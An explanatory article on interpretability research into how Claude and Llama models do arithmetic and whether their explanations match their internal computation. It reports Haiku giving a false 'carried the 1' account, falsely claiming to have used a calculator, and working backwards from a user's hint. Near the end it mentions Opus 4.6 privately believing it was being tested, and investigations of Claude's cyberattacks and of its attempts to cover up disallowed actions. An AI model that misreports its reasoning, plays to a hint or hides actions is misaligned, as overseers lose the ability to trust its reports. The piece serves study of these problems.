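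Individually, many of these neurons look like heuristics, but together they work like a set of clock dials. They are also gated, which lets them multiply two inputs. On questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 take one number through each input and multiply the results, which is the kind of operation the trigonometric identity needs. On plain sums, each input responds to both numbers, so the details of that step remain unclear.

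This favors the clock for Llama-3.1-8B, but Feucht and colleagues warn that other models may not use the same mechanism. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that in models trained from scratch on addition, several strategies work when each number is a single token, and the resulting representations vary randomly with the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate circuits for separate digit positions, which resemble Haiku's last-digit path but not its size estimate.

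A transformer can also learn to carry. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small model trained only on multiplication, with a space before each digit of the answer. The model stores the carried number at the space and uses it to predict the next digit. According to the paper, this is consistent with the findings about heuristics, because the data used to train large language models never required them to carry systematically. Haiku's training data may well not have required it either.

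### The same features outside arithmetic

Lindsey and colleagues found that one of Haiku's lookup-table features, "_6 + _9", is active both in prompts of the format "calc: a+b=" and in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. One example was a table of astronomical measurements. Earlier observation periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes and the current one had started at minute 6, so the next number was likely to be 45. Another was a spreadsheet in which costs rose by about $9,000 a month and had reached $26,880, so the next entry would start with 35.

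The most surprising case was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, and volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 1959 + 36. The attribution graph for Haiku's prediction of the year contained five kinds of feature also seen in simple sums, along with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in a year ending in 0. When the researchers replaced the "_6 + _9" feature with "_9 + _9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected from 9 + 9 = 18. Even if Haiku had memorized the volume's year, that wouldn't explain why the swap changed the last digit correctly. Researchers still don't know how Haiku recognizes that a citation calls for addition, or how it recognizes which numbers to add.

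Llama models also reuse their addition machinery. Asked for the month six months after August, Llama-3.1-8B first computes 6+8=14, using almost the same neurons as for ordinary sums, and then converts 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues showed this by copying part of the internal state from the month question into an unrelated sum, which made the model output 14. Even when the model got a month question wrong, such as twenty months after October, the copied state produced the correct sum, here 30, in 63% of cases, so the model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum to a month.

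Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found that three Llama models each have a shared core of neurons for sums written in symbols, as word problems and as Python code. Sometimes a model solved a problem in one format but not in another. Copying the shared neurons' activity from the successful attempt into the failed one fixed more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction.

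### Sums with more than one step

In a longer calculation, the result of an addition may be only an intermediate step. Haiku completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27, so it has to use 9 without outputting it. According to the attribution graph, the features for 4+5 have two opposing effects. By default they push Haiku to output "9". But other features respond to the type of expression, and when these indicate that a multiplication is still to come, the 4+5 features also activate later features that use 9 as an intermediate result. Lindsey and colleagues think the graph suggests a general strategy, in which the same lookup-table features do the basic arithmetic and the context determines how the result is used.

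The Jacobian lens later showed a longer chain in a newer model. For *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which it correctly completed with 49. The intermediate results are 21 and 42. None of the three numbers appeared in the lens's readout in roughly the first third of the layers. They then rose together until about 71% of the way through the network, where they separated. First 21 reached the top of the readout, then 42 about eight percentage points deeper, and 49 only in the final layers. The researchers also copied internal states between prompts and found that each result mattered to the answer at the depth where the lens had shown it.

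Claude can do a small calculation while writing about something else. In another experiment, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about an old painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" in the later layers and then "seven".

The lens was much better for finding numbers than for changing them. In the 192 swap trials described earlier, number words appeared most weakly in the lens before the swap, and swapping them worked poorly. Claude may calculate with small numbers using representations that the lens doesn't capture. Or the lens may have the wrong directions for them, because its directions are for words such as "seven", and Claude may use a different representation to calculate. Haiku's addition graph makes the second explanation plausible, because features such as "ends in 5" and "near 92" don't correspond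 to any single number word.

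## Why Claude's account of its addition differs from what it did

Lindsey and colleagues tested whether Haiku could describe how it adds. They first told it to answer "What is 36+59?" in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, Haiku replied that it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens (3+5+1=9).

The team also built an attribution graph for the 95 in this conversation. It contained the same input, lookup-table and sum features as the graph for "calc: 36+59=". So Haiku hadn't switched to the school method when the sum came as a question in a chat.

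| Haiku's description | The attribution graph |
|---|---|
| Add 6 and 9 to get 15 | A lookup-table feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5 |
| Carry the 1 | No feature for a carried 1 |
| Add 3, 5 and the carried 1 to get 9 tens | Features for "about 36" and "about 60" lead to a sum of about 92 |
| Do the ones first, then the tens | Find the last digit and the rough size in parallel, then combine them |

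The description matches the graph most closely on the last digits, since Haiku does look up the sum of 6 and 9. But the feature it uses represents only the final 5, whereas Haiku describes getting 15 and carrying the 1.

The interventions on the bare sum are better evidence than the absence of a carry in the graph, because a graph can miss things. In the school method, the tens depend on the carried 1, so disrupting the ones should disrupt the tens too. But reversing the last-digit features left the size estimate mostly intact.

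### Why a model might add one way and explain another

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. A model learns to explain addition by imitating the explanations in its training data. It learns to add as training adjusts its weights to predict numbers better, and the resulting method need not match those explanations.

In the conversation with Frazier and colleagues, Batson gave the example of a text that mentions something that happened in 1971 and goes on to "17 years later in". To predict the next word, the model has to produce 1988 without writing out any steps. Training on many such texts gave Haiku a parallel method that Batson called "vibey almost", but he said "it didn't learn how to describe that algorithm". The people in those texts who explain their arithmetic talk about carrying the one, so Haiku learned to write that explanation.

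This explanation is plausible, but the exchange doesn't test it. The researchers traced the answer but report no graph for the words "carried the 1". Such a graph might show whether those words came entirely from a learned pattern for explaining sums, or partly from the internal states that had produced 95. Those states were still available to Haiku through attention, so Haiku either couldn't put the information into words or had no reason to.

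Haiku may have had no reason to describe its actual method, because "how did you get that?" is ambiguous. A teacher who asks a pupil this usually wants to see that the answer is right, and the school method shows that 36+59 is 95. A pupil who had guessed from the size of the numbers might well give the same reply. Haiku's answer is correct as a justification but false as a report of what happened, and "I added" and "carried" make it sound like a report. One exchange with one model isn't enough to tell whether Haiku was unable to report its method or misunderstood the question. A better test would use many sums and ask directly whether the model had carried a digit or estimated the size of the sum.

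People also misreport how they reach their decisions. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed the evidence and added their own experiments. In one, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favored the pair furthest to the right, but nobody gave its position as a reason. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behavior with common-sense theories about its causes, which is why outside observers tend to guess the same reasons. Lindsey and colleagues propose something similar for Haiku, with the theories coming from training data. The mismatch is weak evidence that Haiku is less able to introspect than a person, because people can't describe most of their mental processes either.

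### Reasoning written before the answer

Haiku explained its method after giving the answer, so the explanation couldn't have influenced the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer, and the model reads the earlier steps as it writes the next one, so the written steps can be part of the computation. Lindsey and colleagues examined three chains of thought to see whether the steps also described the computation correctly.

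In one example, Haiku needed the square root of 0.64 as part of a longer calculation. The graph showed that it found this by computing the square root of 64, so what it wrote matched what it did.

Another problem needed cos(23423), which Haiku can't work out directly. It wrote that it was using a calculator, although it had none. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, only a guess. Lindsey and colleagues call this bullshitting, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making something up without regard for the truth. They can't rule out a computation that the graph missed, such as favoring values near 1 or −1, which are the most likely for the cosine of a random angle.

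In the last case, the user gave Haiku the cosine problem and said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. Haiku's next step would be to multiply the cosine by 5, so, according to the graph, it worked backwards by dividing 4 by 5 and presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine. (For an angle in radians, the real value is about 0.755.) When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5, Haiku's response moved away from 0.8, which confirms that the user's hint affected the supposed calculation.

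When they then varied the hint, Haiku's chain of thought on the cosine problem consistently ended at the answer the user had suggested. On the square-root problem, it always reached the correct answer, despite some second-guessing.

Varying the hint requires no access to the model's internals. Batson suggested a similar check for AI systems that help decide court cases, where a well-written opinion may not give the real reason for a decision. One can remove a fact from the case, run the model again and see whether the decision changes. He also suggested having one model write up the facts and a second model decide from that text alone. People could then read everything the second model knew about the case, though a biased first model might still slant the wording.

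Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the cosine example is somewhat artificial, and they already had a clear guess about what they would find. The graph doesn't show why Haiku used the hint, because it doesn't explain attention. On ordinary problems, written steps often seem to influence the answer, as in the deletion experiment on grade-school math.

### What Claude can report about its internal states

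*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also tests when a model's answers depend on the representations that the Jacobian lens can find. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage that never named the language. The researchers then swapped the lens directions for "Spanish" and "French" and gave the model several tasks.

The model now answered French when asked which language the passage was in, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when that was the task, and it still noticed when the researchers had slipped a French sentence into the Spanish text. The results were similar across eight passages. The lens found "Spanish" about equally often in all the tasks, so a concept can be present in a form the model could report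 even when the current task doesn't depend on it.

A second experiment used text with line breaks at a regular width. The model had to track the length of the lines to continue the text in the same format. It did this well, but the lens showed no numbers, and swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties didn't change where it broke the line. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from F to S.

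So the model had the line length all along, and put it into a reportable form when a question required it. Haiku may use "ends in 5" and "about 92" the way the model uses the line length during ordinary writing, without having them ready to report. The right question might bring them out, which is another reason not to conclude too much from one vague question. But neither experiment asked a model to describe a method, and knowing that a line has 46 characters is different from knowing how one counted them. Nisbett and Wilson similarly argued that people can often report the results of their thinking but not the process.

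In a test closer to introspection, the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 that someone might have implanted a thought in its internal states, and asked what it detected. They wrote the start of its answer, which claimed that it had detected something. When they injected the lens direction for "lightning" while the model was reading the question, it named lightning. It named the injected concept in most trials, and the injection didn't make it write "lightning" elsewhere in the answer.

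This shows that an earlier internal state can determine a later report. It doesn't show that the model can tell whether anyone has implanted a thought, because the researchers had supplied that part of the answer. With nothing injected, the model's most likely answer was "elephant". That word had appeared in the lens while the model read the question, so even this false report of an implanted thought may have drawn on the model's internal state.

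Some link between the lens and the model's reports is unsurprising given how the lens works, so the researchers tested whether other representations of the same concept could also drive a report. They split each concept's representation in two, as they did for the two-hop questions. The part made of lens directions held only 6–7% of the variance. They asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it, then swapped in one part of a different item's representation. Swapping the lens part put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. The remainder's effect fell to zero when they also kept it from affecting the lens directions in later layers.

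Deleting lens directions also changed how Claude described its experience. When asked to narrate its stream of consciousness, Sonnet 4.5 normally used experiential language, but after the deletion its description became detached and mechanical. The same happened when it described a person who had just opened a letter from someone they hadn't heard from in years. The deleted representations seem to support descriptions of experience in general, so the result doesn't show that Claude's descriptions of itself are accurate.

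### Training models to describe internal states

If models explain themselves badly because training never compares their explanations with their computations, better training might help. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reviews several attempts to get models to describe their internal states. Models can do this to some extent without special training. Jack Lindsey found in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) that they can sometimes report concepts that researchers inject. Training a model to answer questions about internal states works much better, but researchers must already know the correct answers. To train a model to explain its addition this way, they would first have to work out how it adds.

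Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who include Batson and Lindsey, avoid this problem with a pair of models trained together. One, the verbalizer, takes an internal state h from the model under study and writes a description z. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the state. Both start as copies of the model under study. Training minimizes the reconstruction error:

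error = the average of ‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

The researchers report how well the pair does as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − error / (the average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average internal state. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing h̄ every time, and a score of 1 means it is perfect. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 0.7. The researchers first trained the pair on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which gave a score of about 0.3–0.4. Further training raised the score to 0.6–0.8.

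Haiku's account of its addition never had to pass a test like this. A description that fits any correct sum contains little information about a particular internal state, so the reconstructor could recover little of that state from it. But the test doesn't require every statement in a description to be true, and some are false. Given a text about a historical dynasty, for example, the verbalizer might name a king the text never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and claims that recur over neighboring tokens are more likely to be true, so the researchers look for themes that recur in the descriptions.

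The researchers also tested the descriptions by editing one. Claude Opus 4.6 completes the couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit", and the description of its internal state at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, along with the related words, and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the model's internal state. This worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

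The method helped researchers find out why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not.

During the same audit, the descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. Nobody can directly check what the model believed, but such descriptions appeared more often for test transcripts than for real conversations, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic.

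A verbalizer describes one internal state at a time, from a middle or late layer. It might reveal that Haiku represents a sum of about 92, but showing how Haiku combines this with the last digit would still take something like an attribution graph.

### Monitoring what models don't write down

A model's wrong account of how it added two numbers does no harm when the answer is right, but a wrong account matters more when people rely on the model's stated reasons to decide whether it is safe. Anthropic describes addressing this problem as one of its interpretability team's aims, and gives the example of "situations where a model's stated reasoning differs from what it’s actually doing".

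The concern has grown as models have become able to do more without writing anything down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) cites Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning in its chain of thought. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Partly for this reason, the team has moved away from its long-term goal of fully explaining neural networks and toward work that could improve safety within about 18 months. It now focuses on detecting misaligned reasoning that models don't put into words, and on finding the causes of unwanted behavior. Recent investigations of Claude's cyberattacks on real people and systems, and of its attempts to cover up disallowed actions, often depended on what the model had been "thinking" when it acted. Anthropic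 already uses production monitors that build on tools for translating internal states into text, but Lindsey says these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a main safeguard.
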